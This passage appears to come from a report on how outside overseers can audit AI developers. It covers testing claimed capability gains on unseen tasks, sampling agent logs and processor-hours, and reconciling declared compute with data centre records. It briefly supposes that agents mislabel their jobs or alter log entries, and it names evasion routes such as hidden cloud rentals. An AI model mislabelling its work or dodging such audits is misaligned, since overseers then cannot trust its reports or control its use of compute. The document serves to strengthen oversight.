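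### Checks that outsiders can run

An overseer can test an organization's claims without seeing all its secrets. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The same approach works for claims about growth, such as "our AI's test score rose by 5 points this year" or "8% of our compute went into training".

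Outsiders can check the improvement an organization reports by running tasks the organization has never seen. They should choose the test date and compare cryptographic hashes of the weights to confirm that they are testing the model the organization uses. Suppose the organization reports a rise from 70% to 75%, while the outsiders measure a rise from 70% to 85% on 400 tasks of similar difficulty. Each outside score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap.

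If the model runs on the organization's servers, the tasks may end up in its logs, so outsiders should use each batch of tasks only once. They also have to run the previous model on each batch to check how hard the tasks are. Four rounds a year with 400 new tasks each would need 1,600 tasks, and somebody has to pay to have them written.

Sampling lets outsiders check what agents were working on without reading all the logs. If agents have mislabelled 2% of their jobs, a random sample of 150 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one of the mislabelled ones. The overseer must draw the sample after the organization has sealed its logs, because otherwise agents could alter the chosen entries.

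A simple random sample of jobs can miss the most important one, because a single training run may use more compute than thousands of small repairs. It is better to sample hours of processor time and check what the processor was doing in each one. If 5% of processor time goes to undeclared training, 60 randomly chosen hours have a 95% chance of including some of it.

Neither kind of sample can catch work that never entered the logs. For that, an overseer can compare the organization's declared use of compute with records that someone else keeps, such as the data centre operator. In this invented example, an organization has 1,000 processors for 30 days:

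| Use | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Services to the public | 400,000 |
| Internal agents | 180,000 |
| Training | 60,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 40,000 |
| Declared total | 680,000 |
| Operator's total | 720,000 |
| Unexplained | 40,000 |

The missing hours are less than 6% of the total, but they equal two thirds of the declared training, so the organization could be training its AI far more than it reports. The overseer should compare the gap with the activity they are worried about, and ask the operator when the missing hours occurred. A gap spread evenly over the month probably comes from poor metering, while 400 processors busy for 100 hours in a row look much more like a training run.

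The organization could evade this check by renting processors from a company the overseer doesn't know about. The best lead would then be its payments to cloud suppliers, which an auditor could find by tracing invoices, regardless of how the accounts label the payments.
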